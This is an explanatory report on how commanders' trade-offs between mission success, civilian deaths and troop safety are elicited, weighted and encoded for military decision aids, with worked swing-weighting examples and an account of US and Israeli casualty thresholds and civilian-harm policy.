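# Eliciting and combining commanders' value trade-offs for AI decision aids in war

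## What is a commander trading off, and what does a weight mean?

Before an operation, a military staff usually drafts several candidate plans, called courses of action, and the commander picks one. The plans differ in how likely they are to achieve the mission, how many civilians they will probably kill or injure, and how well they protect the commander's own troops, which armed forces call force protection. One plan is seldom best on all three, so the commander has to accept a worse result on one to get a better result on another. Decision analysis, a branch of operations research, has methods for expressing these trade-offs as numbers. Software that ranks plans needs some version of those numbers, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately.

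Suppose an enemy battalion holds a town, and a commander has two plans for capturing it. Under the fast plan, artillery and aircraft destroy the defended buildings, and infantry move in after two days. Few of the attacking soldiers die, but the bombardment kills families sheltering in the cellars. Under the slow plan, infantry clear the town street by street over two weeks and use heavy weapons sparingly. More civilians survive, but more of the attacking soldiers die and some of the defenders probably escape.

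The American-led coalition faced something similar in 2017 at Raqqa, the Syrian city that the Islamic State group treated as its capital. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, later studied the battle for the Pentagon. It found that the coalition encircled the city to shorten the campaign and used few of its own ground troops to limit the risk to them, according to CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians*. The encirclement pushed the militants deeper into the city and prevented humanitarian corridors. The battle caused as many as 1,600 civilian casualties and destroyed an estimated 60 to 80 percent of the city. RAND said that driving the militants into less populated areas "would have allowed more fighters to escape and potentially lengthened the campaign", but with clearly less risk to civilians (Al-Monitor, 2022). It called the reliance on air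 power a "considerable risk trade-off", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn't do enough to lessen civilian casualties*.

These judgements, made after the fact, show what the coalition gave up and for what, but not at what rate. Commanders' written orders can have the same gap. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who led NATO forces in Afghanistan, told his troops that disciplined use of force "entails risks to our troops" and asked for it anyway. He did not specify in that passage how much risk to accept. The text is in the International Committee of the Red Cross's collection as *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*.

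### What the law rules out

The law of war rules out some plans before any weighing starts. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set out the rules in its review of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. Distinction requires commanders to direct attacks only at military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. Precautions require commanders to do everything practicable to verify a target, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

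The rule of distinction forbids attacks directed at civilians, so a commander may not trade it against military gain. Planners have to exclude any plan that works by bombing civilians before they compare the rest, because in a weighted sum a large enough military gain can offset a great deal of civilian harm. The commander also has a duty of precautions, which still applies to the plan that ranks highest. If the staff could practicably change that plan to spare civilians, the commander must make the change.

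Proportionality is harder to apply because it requires a comparison. The ICTY committee listed questions that the principle leaves open, including what relative values to assign to military advantage and civilian injury, and how far a commander must endanger his own forces to limit civilian casualties. It doubted that a human rights lawyer would assign the same values as an experienced combat commander. It used the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as its standard, and expected such commanders to agree in many clear cases and disagree in close ones.

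The law left NATO some freedom to protect its crews, but did not specify how much. For part of the campaign, NATO aircraft flew no lower than 15,000 feet. The committee saw nothing inherently unlawful in flying above the reach of enemy air defences, though it accepted that crews at that height might be unable to verify a target with the naked eye. It concluded that modern technology had made up for this in the vast majority of cases.

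### The additive value model

Analysts begin by turning each concern into a criterion, a measured aspect on which they compare the plans, such as expected civilian deaths or the probability of holding the town. For each criterion they fix a range, the span from the worst level to the best level that they will consider. Then they score every plan with the additive value model:

$$V(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,v_i(a), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

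Here *a* is a course of action and *V(a)* is its overall score. The index *i* runs through the *n* criteria. The value of *a* on criterion *i* is *v_i(a)*, which is 0 at the worst end of the range and 1 at the best. The weight *w_i* is the share of total value that comes from moving criterion *i* from worst to best. The overall score is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call this the most commonly used model in their field. Both taught at West Point, and their main example is the US Army's study for the 2005 round of base closures, which scored about 100 installations with a single model of this kind. Wall and MacKenzie (2015), in *Multiple Objective Decision Making*, teach the same method at the Naval Postgraduate School, using the example of an invented country choosing an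 air-defence radar. Openly stated weights mostly come from decisions like these, about bases and equipment, and experience with them does not carry over to decisions about civilian deaths, even though the mathematics is the same.

Someone has to choose the shape of the value function *v_i*, and that choice is already a judgement. In the radar example, extending the range from 200 to 300 kilometres adds 0.18 to the value, while going from 700 to 800 adds only 0.012, because 700 kilometres is far enough. A curve of that shape for deaths would count later deaths in the tally for less than earlier ones, whereas a straight line would count each death the same.

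Adding up the terms is also an assumption. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, write that the additive form "disallows interactions in value between criteria". For example, a commander may feel that civilian deaths are worse when the attack fails, since then people died for nothing, but no set of weights in an additive model can represent that view.

Causal links between criteria can create a different problem, double counting. McChrystal argued in his directive that civilian casualties alienate the population and that losing popular support loses the war. By that argument, civilian harm also lowers the chance of mission success. If the staff's estimate of mission success already includes this alienation, and the commander also has it in mind when weighting civilian deaths, the model counts it twice.

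### Why a weight needs a range

Asking an officer how important civilian lives are compared with the mission poses what Parnell and Trainor call an inadequately defined question. They note that the "importance weights" recorded from such answers have no mathematical definition. The UK government's guidance for analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), illustrates the problem with a family buying a car. Safety matters enormously to them, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it doesn't help them choose between the cars.

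An example with invented numbers, using the two plans for the town, shows how much damage the mistake can do. Suppose the staff gives both plans a value of 0.8 on the mission. It forecasts 30 civilian deaths and 2 soldiers' deaths for the fast plan, and 6 civilian deaths and 8 soldiers' deaths for the slow one. The commander gives a weight of 0.40 to civilian deaths and 0.30 each to the mission and to soldiers' deaths. All value functions are straight lines, and the range for soldiers' deaths is 0 to 10. The rows below differ only in the range that an analyst entered for civilian deaths.

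| Range for civilian deaths | Score, fast plan | Score, slow plan | Civilian deaths per soldier's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 3 |
| 0 to 80 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 6 |

The highest-scoring option changes even though the commander has not changed his mind and the forecasts are the same. On the shorter range, a weight of 0.40 is spread over 40 deaths, so each civilian death lowers an option's total value by 0.01. The longer range spreads the same weight over 80 deaths, which halves the reduction per death to 0.005.

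To keep the commander's priorities the same when the range of civilian deaths doubles, the analyst would have to double the raw weight on civilian deaths and then rescale all the weights to sum to 1. That gives about 0.57 for civilian deaths and 0.21 for each of the others, and the slow plan ranks first again. Swing weighting builds this correction into the questions by asking people to compare the moves from worst to best, rather than to judge importance in the abstract.

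The last column of the table is the exchange rate, how much of one criterion the weights give up for one unit of another. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, describes the same idea as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. With straight-line values it follows directly from the weights *w* and the lengths of the ranges *R*, where *S* stands for soldiers' deaths and *C* for civilian deaths:

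$$\text{exchange rate}=\frac{w_S/R_S}{w_C/R_C}=\frac{0.30/10}{0.40/40}=3$$

The weights in the example imply that one soldier's death is as bad as three civilian deaths, though nobody said so and the commander might reject the statement if he heard it. Any model of this form that puts positive weight on both criteria contains some such rate, and every ranking it produces depends on it. With curved value functions, the rate varies across the range but never disappears. Using a weighted sum already puts soldiers' and civilians' lives on one scale, though whether anyone ought to do so is a separate moral dispute.

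Working backwards from a decision gives less information, only a bound on the rate. The slow plan would result in 24 fewer civilian deaths but 6 more soldier deaths than the fast plan, so a commander who thinks in this additive way and picks it is treating a soldier's death as no worse than four civilian deaths. Picking the fast plan implies that it is at least as bad as four. Even these bounds hold only if the two plans are equal in every other respect. The options at Raqqa were not, since a slower approach might have let fighters escape and lengthened the war, so a critic cannot infer a ratio of lives from the coalition's decision.

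Some commanders do not decide by adding up weighted values. An officer might rule out every plan above a fixed number of expected civilian deaths and then choose whichever remaining plan is safest for the troops. That officer has no single exchange rate, because even a small gain in troop safety outweighs any increase in expected civilian deaths that stays within the limit, but no gain justifies exceeding it. Armed forces mostly govern civilian harm in operations through limits and levels of approval. So although every weighted model implies an exchange rate, there is much less reason to think every commander has one.

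### How bad, and how many

Each term in the sum combines a forecast with a value judgement. For civilian deaths, the forecast is how many a plan will cause. It depends on blast effects, who is in the building and what the enemy does next, and events can prove it wrong. The value judgement is how bad those deaths are compared with a failed mission or dead soldiers, and no later body count can confirm or refute it. Wall and MacKenzie keep the decision maker's preferences separate from their table of each radar's measured performance, which lists, for example, an availability of 0.79 for the existing pair and 0.98 for one of the new models.

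The final score combines the forecasts with the weights. In the town example, halving both forecasts of civilian deaths has the same effect on the ranking as halving the penalty for each death, and either change puts the fast plan on top. A commander who sees only the ranking cannot tell whether that plan won because the forecast of deaths was low or because the penalty for each death was low. Better intelligence can help with a doubtful forecast, but a doubtful weight needs another conversation with whoever is responsible for it.

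Weights can also depend on forecasts. In the radar example, resistance to jamming starts with a weight of zero within radar performance. When intelligence suggests that the enemy will fit jammers to its bombers, the weight rises to 0.75 and a different radar ranks first. The country's values need not have changed. Jamming resistance is useful only as a means, so its weight depends on an unstated prediction about the enemy. Weights on things that matter in themselves, such as deaths, should depend less on forecasts, which is a good reason to define criteria as outcomes and leave capabilities to the forecasters.

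A decision about force protection can also make estimates of civilian harm less reliable. By limiting the number of its own ground troops at Raqqa, the coalition lost reliable information for telling fighters from civilians, according to RAND's findings as reported by CBS News.

Using expected numbers involves another value judgement, about risk. A strike that will certainly kill 20 people and a strike with a one-in-ten chance of killing 200 both have 20 expected deaths, so a model built on expected deaths scores them the same, though many people would not. Parnell and Trainor note that ordinary value functions leave out attitudes to risk, which need a different kind of function called a utility function.

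### From a person's judgement to a program's ranking

A decision aid is software that ranks, recommends or generates options while a person formally decides. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) trace rule-based military versions back decades and describe newer ones that learn from data to recognise patterns, predict scenarios or recommend courses of action. They warn that, despite the word "support" in their name, these systems can also weaken the part people play in decisions.

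The newer kind is in heavy use. AI helped US forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Pentagon made one such platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, a program of record in March 2026, which gives it long-term status. Maven analyses satellite, drone, radar and other intelligence data to identify potential targets. This is mostly forecasting and recognition, which differs from ranking whole plans by a commander's priorities.

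For a decision aid to do the second job, a commander's priorities must go through up to three steps. Elicitation is the structured questioning used to obtain a person's weights. Aggregation combines several people's weights or rankings into one, which a headquarters needs whenever the commander, the lawyers, the allies and the political leadership disagree. Encoding puts the result into software, alongside forecasts that usually come from someone else. An error at one step can go unnoticed at the others. Careful questioning does not help if a programmer later changes a range, as the table above shows, and correct code will still apply a weight that the commander gave in answer to a badly posed question.

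## How do armed forces set these priorities now?

Armed forces write their priorities down mostly as instructions, ranked lists and rules about who may approve a strike. Numerical weights appear in one US planning tool, the decision matrix, where they work differently from the weights in the additive value model. Most of the published detail is American.

### Commander's intent and the choice of criteria

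A commander's intent is a short written statement of what the operation is for and what situation it should produce. The student guide of the US military's Joint Targeting School (2017) places it early in a seven-step planning process, before the staff drafts any courses of action. The staff then usually develops no more than three courses of action, tests each against the enemy's likely responses, and compares them on criteria the commander and staff have chosen. The commander also sets targeting priorities, restricts certain munitions and issues a no-strike list.

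Commanders use this guidance to tell subordinates what matters and to rule out some actions, but they need not specify how much of one value to give up for another. McChrystal's 2009 directive is an example.

Leaving out a criterion can matter more than weighting it wrongly. In a teaching example, Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a commander tells the staff to consider tempo, risk, logistics, political or international considerations, how well each plan deals with the enemy's centres of gravity, and potential friendly casualties. The list does not include civilian deaths. Staff using it could count them under political considerations but could not give them a separate weight.

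### The weighted decision matrix

US Army staffs can compare plans with a decision matrix, which now appears in the Army's planning manual, FM 5-0. As a 2016 article in the professional journal Army Chemical Review explains, the staff ranks the plans on each criterion, giving 1 to the best, then multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. The lowest total is best. The chief of staff or executive officer normally sets the weights, following the commander's guidance.

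In the journal's example, a plan's rank on each criterion is its score, and the lowest total wins. Two plans are each best on one of two criteria, so without weights they tie at 3 points. If the staff doubles the weight on the more important criterion, the plan that is best on it wins by 4 points to 5. If the staff doubles the wrong weight, the other plan wins by the same margin. Army Chemical Review also warns against giving a criterion too much weight. With three criteria weighted 6, 3 and 2, a plan that ranks first only on the heaviest scores 16 and beats a plan that ranks first on the other two, which scores 17.

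Each of these weights applies to a difference of one place in the ranking, however large the difference in outcomes, whereas each weight in the additive model is tied to a specific range of outcomes. The fast plan for capturing the town ranks second on civilian deaths whether the staff forecasts 30 or 300, so it receives the same penalty in both cases.

Ranking also makes the result depend on which other plans the staff includes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the staff treats the fast and slow plans as equal on the mission and gives civilian deaths a weight of 3 and soldiers' deaths a weight of 2. The staff then adds a badly designed third plan.

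| Plan | Civilian deaths | Soldiers' deaths | Total with two plans | Total with three plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Slow | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Third | 40 | 5 | – | 13 |

With two plans, the slow one wins. The third plan is worse than the fast plan on both criteria, so nobody would choose it. But it beats the slow plan on soldiers' deaths, which moves the slow plan from second place to third on that criterion and adds 2 points to its total. The fast plan now wins, although the weights and the forecasts for the original two plans haven't changed.

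In April 2016 the U.S. Army amended *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), the manual that then contained the matrix, to correct errors in how it told staffs to weight criteria. The Joint Targeting School warns that the comparison of plans is subjective and "should not be turned into a mathematical equation". The school cares most that the staff can explain to the commander why one plan is better. An officer who follows that advice uses the matrix to organise a briefing, and a weight of 2 may mean only that someone thought the criterion mattered more. Copying that weight into a decision aid would give it a precision that whoever chose it never intended.

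### Target lists and risk ratings

After the commander chooses a plan, target lists also set out the priorities. A high-payoff target is one the force must find and successfully attack for the commander's mission to succeed. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), a board led by the commander or a delegate approves the high-payoff target list and the lists of targets that units may not strike or may strike only under restrictions. Civil affairs officers nominate civilian sites for the no-strike list, and military lawyers check targets against the law and the rules of engagement. The high-payoff list ranks enemy assets by their importance to the mission but does not include how many civilian or friendly deaths each is worth.

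For judging individual targets, an appendix to the manual offers a scoring tool called CARVER. The staff gives each target 1 to 5 points on six factors:

- criticality, meaning the target's value
- accessibility
- recuperability, meaning how long the enemy would need to repair or replace it
- vulnerability
- effect
- recognisability

Harm to civilians is scored under "effect", which also covers military and political results. A 4 means a favourable impact with no adverse impact on civilians, a 3 means a favourable impact with some adverse impact on civilians, and a 1 means an unfavourable impact with assured harm to them. A commander who sees only the number cannot separate the military gain from the civilian harm. If a staff adds the six scores, effect can move the total by only 4 points out of a possible 24, so high scores for being easy to reach and recognise can offset the worst score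 on civilians. Some of the scale is also loosely worded. For criticality, the manual defines scores of 4, 3 and 1 in the same way, saying that losing the target "would reduce mission performance".

US staffs also assess risk to the mission and risk to the force. They typically rate each as a level such as low, medium or high, based on how likely a hazard is and how bad it would be. The level helps determine how senior an officer must be to accept the risk. The ratings do not rank a plan with medium risk to the mission and high risk to the force against one with the levels reversed, so the officer who accepts the risk has to make that comparison.

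### Collateral damage estimation and casualty thresholds

For air strikes, US forces handle harm to civilians through a separate process called collateral damage estimation, which Defense Daily described in 2021. Analysts study when civilians are near a target, use algorithms to estimate what different weapons would do, and recommend ways to reduce the harm, such as striking at night or using a bomb that throws fewer fragments.

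For years, commanders then compared the estimate with a casualty threshold, which US doctrine called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the estimate was higher, the strike commander had to ask for approval from the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defense secretary or the president, depending on the case. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* likewise defines the value as the number of civilian casualties an operation can cause without approval from senior leaders.

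Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander of the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the practice grew out of a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. A drone had found Omar leaving his house with four other people. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida said nobody could prove it, and the general in charge held fire. A few months later, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, held a conference to agree on thresholds in advance. If the threshold was six and only four people were present, a commander could strike without repeating that argument. By this account, the threshold began as a way to permit strikes as much as to restrain them.

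The civilian casualty threshold changed from war to war and from target to target. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) relied on six unnamed defence officials, who described a sliding scale based on the target's value and location. A higher threshold might apply to a single city block for a few hours.

| Campaign | Reported threshold | Source |
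|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily |
| Iraq, from 2007 | up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Iraq and Syria, early in the campaign against Islamic State | 0 for most targets | Defense Daily |
| Iraq and Syria, from late 2015 | up to 10 in some areas | Military Times |

Defense Daily dates the last change to the end of 2016, but Military Times had already reported it in April of that year. According to HeraldNet's *New war rules emphasize need to avoid civilian casualties*, senior officials also confirmed the figure of 10 for critical targets and said they had made the change because of concerns that the military was not aggressive enough.

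How much a threshold restrained commanders depended on their superiors. In 2014 commanders identified seven buildings that Islamic State was using as headquarters in Raqqa, but did not strike them because civilians were too close. Later, Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, with a phone call to ask for authority for a threshold of 15. Austin told him every time to do what he thought best, so the threshold did not prevent any of those strikes.

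A threshold also limits only the number of civilian deaths that planners predict. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. Marc Garlasco, who selected targets for the Pentagon in 2003, told Defense Daily that his team had relied on old Iraqi census figures and that the military does not compare its predicted deaths with the actual ones. The Pentagon called its estimation process rigorous.

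The Pentagon stopped using the thresholds in 2018. A spokesman said it had not found them "to be either effective or useful". Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that without a number, officers don't have to discuss which casualties are acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, said harm falls when the threshold is low. That is plausible but hard to establish, because the US raised its threshold as it moved into heavier fighting for cities such as Ramadi, which would have raised the toll anyway. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a threshold of zero goes well beyond what the law requires and lengthens the war, giving the enemy more time to commit atrocities. His objection depends on a forecast of how long the war will last, which a threshold for single strikes does not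 take into account.

### The figures reported for Gaza

Israel's military leadership loosened its rules for air strikes at 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, hours after the Hamas attack, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The order let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians might die, according to Reuters' summary, *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024). The Jerusalem Post, citing the same investigation, reported that officers could previously risk up to five civilian deaths, and on rare occasions ten. For some senior Hamas leaders, the number of civilian deaths risked exceeded 100. An order on October 8 allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day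 in total, according to Common Dreams' summary.

The Israeli magazine +972 had published similar numbers in April 2024, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Two of its sources said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative marked by Lavender, an AI system for identifying suspected fighters. Earlier, the army had allowed none for low-ranking militants. The sources also said that the army had several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a battalion or brigade commander.

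In response to the Lavender reports, the Israeli military denied that it approves civilian harm by category and said it assesses the expected harm and military advantage separately for each target. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the military later told the New York Times it had changed its rules of engagement but had kept to lawful means and methods. One senior officer told the Times that the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat.

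### Why a threshold is not a weight

Under a threshold of 10 expected deaths, a strike with nine is treated the same as a strike with none, while a strike with 11 goes to a superior. A weighted model would count every expected death and has no cut-off. A daily cap is a separate control, because a threshold for each strike doesn't limit the total. Twenty-five strikes with 20 expected deaths each would add up to 500. An attack below the threshold can also be legally disproportionate if the military gain is small.

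When the threshold rises with the rank of the target, however, it gives some information about an exchange rate. Let *m* be the value that a commander's additive model gives to killing a particular target. With a straight-line value function, each expected civilian death costs *w_C/R_C*, so the strike breaks even at

$$c^*=\frac{m}{w_C/R_C}$$

expected deaths. The weight and the range are the same for every target, so the break-even numbers for two targets have the same ratio as their military values. If the figures reported for Gaza were break-even numbers, killing a senior commander would be worth at least five times as much as killing a junior operative, and killing the junior operative would be worth up to 20 civilian deaths.

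The US thresholds for civilian deaths marked the point at which a superior wanted to decide, rather than a break-even number. Gersten said that the threshold was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. If zero were a break-even number, killing the low-level commander would have had no military value, yet the coalition bombed such men. The threshold also depended on how far the superior trusted his subordinates and, as one retired officer told Military Times, on how sensitive the local population was to foreign troops. The scale shows that commanders would accept more civilian deaths to kill a more important enemy, and roughly how many more, but not how many deaths would make them refuse a strike.

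None of this evidence shows an armed force eliciting numerical weights on mission success, civilian harm and force protection together for a live operation. The decision matrix can include all three, but it applies its weights to rankings, and the casualty thresholds leave out soldiers' lives. Some of the guidance is classified, including the US instruction on collateral damage estimation, so such weights may exist in secret. For now, the developer of a decision aid would have to ask commanders for the weights.

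### The US civilian harm policy since 2022

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The plan placed specialists in the regional commands, created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and led to a department-wide instruction in December 2023. It also called for "red teams", independent staff who challenge a plan or the identification of a target, and for standard terms for the certainty of intelligence judgements. These measures were meant to improve forecasts and procedures, and did not specify how much weight to give civilian deaths relative to other losses.

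The plan stalled before the Pentagon finished it. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025, but had fully met none by the end of September 2025. Slow hiring and weak oversight had caused delays from the start. In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary proposed cutting or closing the centre, and in May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026. Meanwhile, the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm, the steering committee stopped meeting and many of the staff left. The inspector general noted that the law still requires both the centre and a policy on civilian casualties. The under secretary for policy disagreed that the department needed a plan to ensure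 compliance, and the Joint Staff said it was still meeting its legal requirements.

Hegseth has condemned "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement", and the Army's leadership called the civilian-protection programme redundant. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that in early 2025 Hegseth asked senior commanders to choose between cutting the programme by 65 percent, reducing it to a small office in Washington and abolishing it. Nine chose the smallest cut, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets and make US operations less efficient. Much of this dispute is about predicting the effects of cutting the programme. If the commanders are right, it served both the mission and civilians at a cost of about $80 million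 a year, and a commander would have to care very little about either to prefer saving the money. If Hegseth is right that such restraints get in the way of fighting, commanders do have to trade civilian protection against military effectiveness.

By the time the US attacked Iran in 2026, the programme's staff had fallen from just under 200 to about two dozen, and Central Command had one of its 16 specialists left. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said the administration had also lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and widened the categories of targets. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work on civilian harm.

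The policy may partly return. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported him. The proposal was still pending in August, when ProPublica reported it. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that a multinational group on protecting civilians in combat, co-founded by the US, met at NATO headquarters in September without an American delegation.

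## How does swing weighting turn a commander's judgement into numbers?

Swing weighting is a structured interview. The analyst describes an imaginary plan that is the worst it could be on every criterion, then asks which criterion the commander would most want to raise from worst to best. The commander scores the other improvements relative to that one, and the analyst divides each score by the total to get the weights.

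Suppose a brigade commander has to capture a bridge, and his staff has drafted three plans that its lawyers consider lawful. In plan A, the brigade attacks at once behind heavy artillery fire. In plan B, it waits a day for civilians to leave and then attacks with little artillery, but more of its soldiers die. In plan C, it surrounds the defenders for two days until they run short of ammunition. The staff compares the plans on delay, deaths in the brigade and civilian deaths. All the figures below are invented.

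### The interview step by step

The analyst first sets a range for each criterion: 0 to 48 hours of delay, 0 to 20 deaths among the commander's troops and 0 to 40 civilian deaths. The ranges for deaths go beyond the worst forecasts for the three plans, so the staff can add a fourth plan later without repeating the interview.

Next, the analyst asks the commander to picture the worst case, in which the brigade takes the bridge 48 hours late and 20 of his soldiers and 40 civilians die. The analyst then asks which one of those numbers he would reduce to zero if he could change only one. He picks civilian deaths, so the swing from 40 to zero gets 100 points. Relative to that, he rates eliminating his soldiers' deaths at 80 points and eliminating the delay at 60.

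The scores add up to 240. Dividing each score by this total gives weights of 0.25 for delay, 0.333 for own deaths and 0.417 for civilian deaths. The staff can then score the plans with the additive value model, which in this example uses straight-line value functions. Plan A's 30 civilian deaths are three quarters of the way from the best end of the range to the worst, so they have a value of 0.25. This adds 0.25 × 0.417 = 0.104 to the plan's score.

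| Plan | Delay, own deaths, civilian deaths | From delay | From own deaths | From civilian deaths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 h, 5, 30 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.104 | 0.604 |
| B | 24 h, 12, 5 | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.365 | 0.623 |
| C | 48 h, 2, 12 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.292 | 0.592 |

Plan B ranks first, but the analyst still has to explain what the commander's answers imply. The commander gave 80 points to saving 20 soldiers, or 4 points each, and 100 points to saving 40 civilians, or 2.5 points each. So although civilian harm has the largest weight, one soldier's death counts as much as 1.6 civilian deaths. Each hour of delay lowers a plan's score by 1.25 points, which means the commander would accept 24 more civilian deaths, or 15 more deaths among his own soldiers, to avoid two days' delay.

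He may disagree when he hears this. If he thinks a soldier's death and a civilian's should count the same, the score for own deaths has to fall from 80 to 50, and plan B's lead grows. If he thinks a soldier's death is as bad as three civilian deaths, the score has to rise to 150, and plan C comes first. (Own deaths would then be the largest swing, so the analyst would rescale the scores to make it 100.) I would not trust a set of weights on human lives if the analyst had stopped at the weights and never discussed with the commander what they imply.

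### How firm are the answers?

Plan B's lead is sensitive to the 60 points the commander gave delay. With the other two scores unchanged, plan B comes first only if delay gets between 45 and 69 points. At 70 points plan A would come first, and at 40 points plan C would. Few people could say with confidence that two days' delay is worth 60 points and not 70.

The analyst can look for contradictions with the balance beam method, which Parnell and Trainor list among the standard techniques. The decision maker compares groups of swings. This commander should prefer removing the delay and all his own losses together, worth 140 points, to saving all the civilians, worth 100. If he says the opposite, at least one score is wrong. *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* describes two further checks. In its experiment, 200 subjects used four methods to weight criteria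 for choosing a US nuclear waste site. The researchers tested whether each person's rankings agreed with that person's numerical answers, and whether different methods gave similar weights.

A commander can also give a range of points instead of a single number, using the version of swing weighting in *Decision support by interval SMART/SWING* (2005). If he says that delay is worth 50 to 65 points, plan B is best across the whole range. If he says 50 to 75, the analyst can rule out plan C as the best but can't tell whether A or B is better, and knows to go back to the question about delay.

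In *Value-Focused Thinking in the Presence of Weight Ambiguity*, a US Air Force master's thesis, Porter (2004) replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution because he thinks a decision maker's stated preferences may change over time. He then runs a simulation to find the spread of scores for each option. In the bridge example, if every score for delay from 40 to 80 were equally likely, plan B would come first 60 percent of the time, plan A 27.5 percent and plan C 12.5 percent. These percentages reflect uncertainty about the commander's priorities, but not about how many people will die.

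### What the rival methods ask

The simplest alternative is direct rating, in which the decision maker states weights that add up to 1. Wall and MacKenzie consider this feasible for up to three or four criteria. With more, they suggest grouping the criteria and weighting one group at a time, but the grouping can change the result. Their radar model has six criteria in three groups. If an officer says everything is equally important, availability gets a weight of one sixth if he means the six criteria and one third if he means the three groups. Direct rating also lets him answer without thinking about ranges. In the bridge example, equal weights would put plan A first and treat one soldier's death as equal to two civilian deaths, only because the range for civilian deaths is twice as wide.

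In SMART, the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique, the decision maker judges ratios of importance, typically by giving the least important criterion 10 points and scoring the others upwards from there. The original version did not mention ranges. Its inventor, Ward Edwards, later disowned it for that omission, and Edwards and Barron (1994) wrote in *SMARTS and SMARTER* that "this error is the reason why SMART is not intellectually acceptable". They proposed replacing it with either SMARTS, which uses swings much as in the interview above, or SMARTER, in which the decision maker only ranks the swings and a formula sets the weights.

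That formula has a neat derivation. If the commander says only that civilian deaths come first, own deaths second and delay third, his weights could be any three numbers in that order that add up to 1. Plotted on a graph, the possible combinations form a triangle. At one corner, civilian deaths have all the weight (1, 0, 0). At another, they share it equally with own deaths (½, ½, 0). At the last, all three criteria have equal weight (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). SMARTER takes the centre of the triangle, which is the average of its corners:

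$$w_1=\frac{1+\frac12+\frac13}{3}=0.61,\qquad w_2=\frac{0+\frac12+\frac13}{3}=0.28,\qquad w_3=\frac{0+0+\frac13}{3}=0.11$$

For *n* criteria, the weight on the one ranked *k*th is

$$w_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

The centre is a reasonable guess if nothing else is known about the commander, but he never chose it. Wall and MacKenzie describe two other formulas that use the same ranking. Rank sum gives the three criteria 3, 2 and 1 points, and rank reciprocal gives them 1, ½ and ⅓. The table shows all three formulas applied to the bridge, alongside equal weights and the swing weights.

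| Method | Weights on delay, own deaths, civilian deaths | Civilian deaths per soldier's death | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.0 | A |
| Swing weighting | 0.25, 0.33, 0.42 | 1.6 | B |
| Rank sum | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 | 1.3 | B |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.18, 0.27, 0.55 | 1.0 | B |
| SMARTER | 0.11, 0.28, 0.61 | 0.9 | B |

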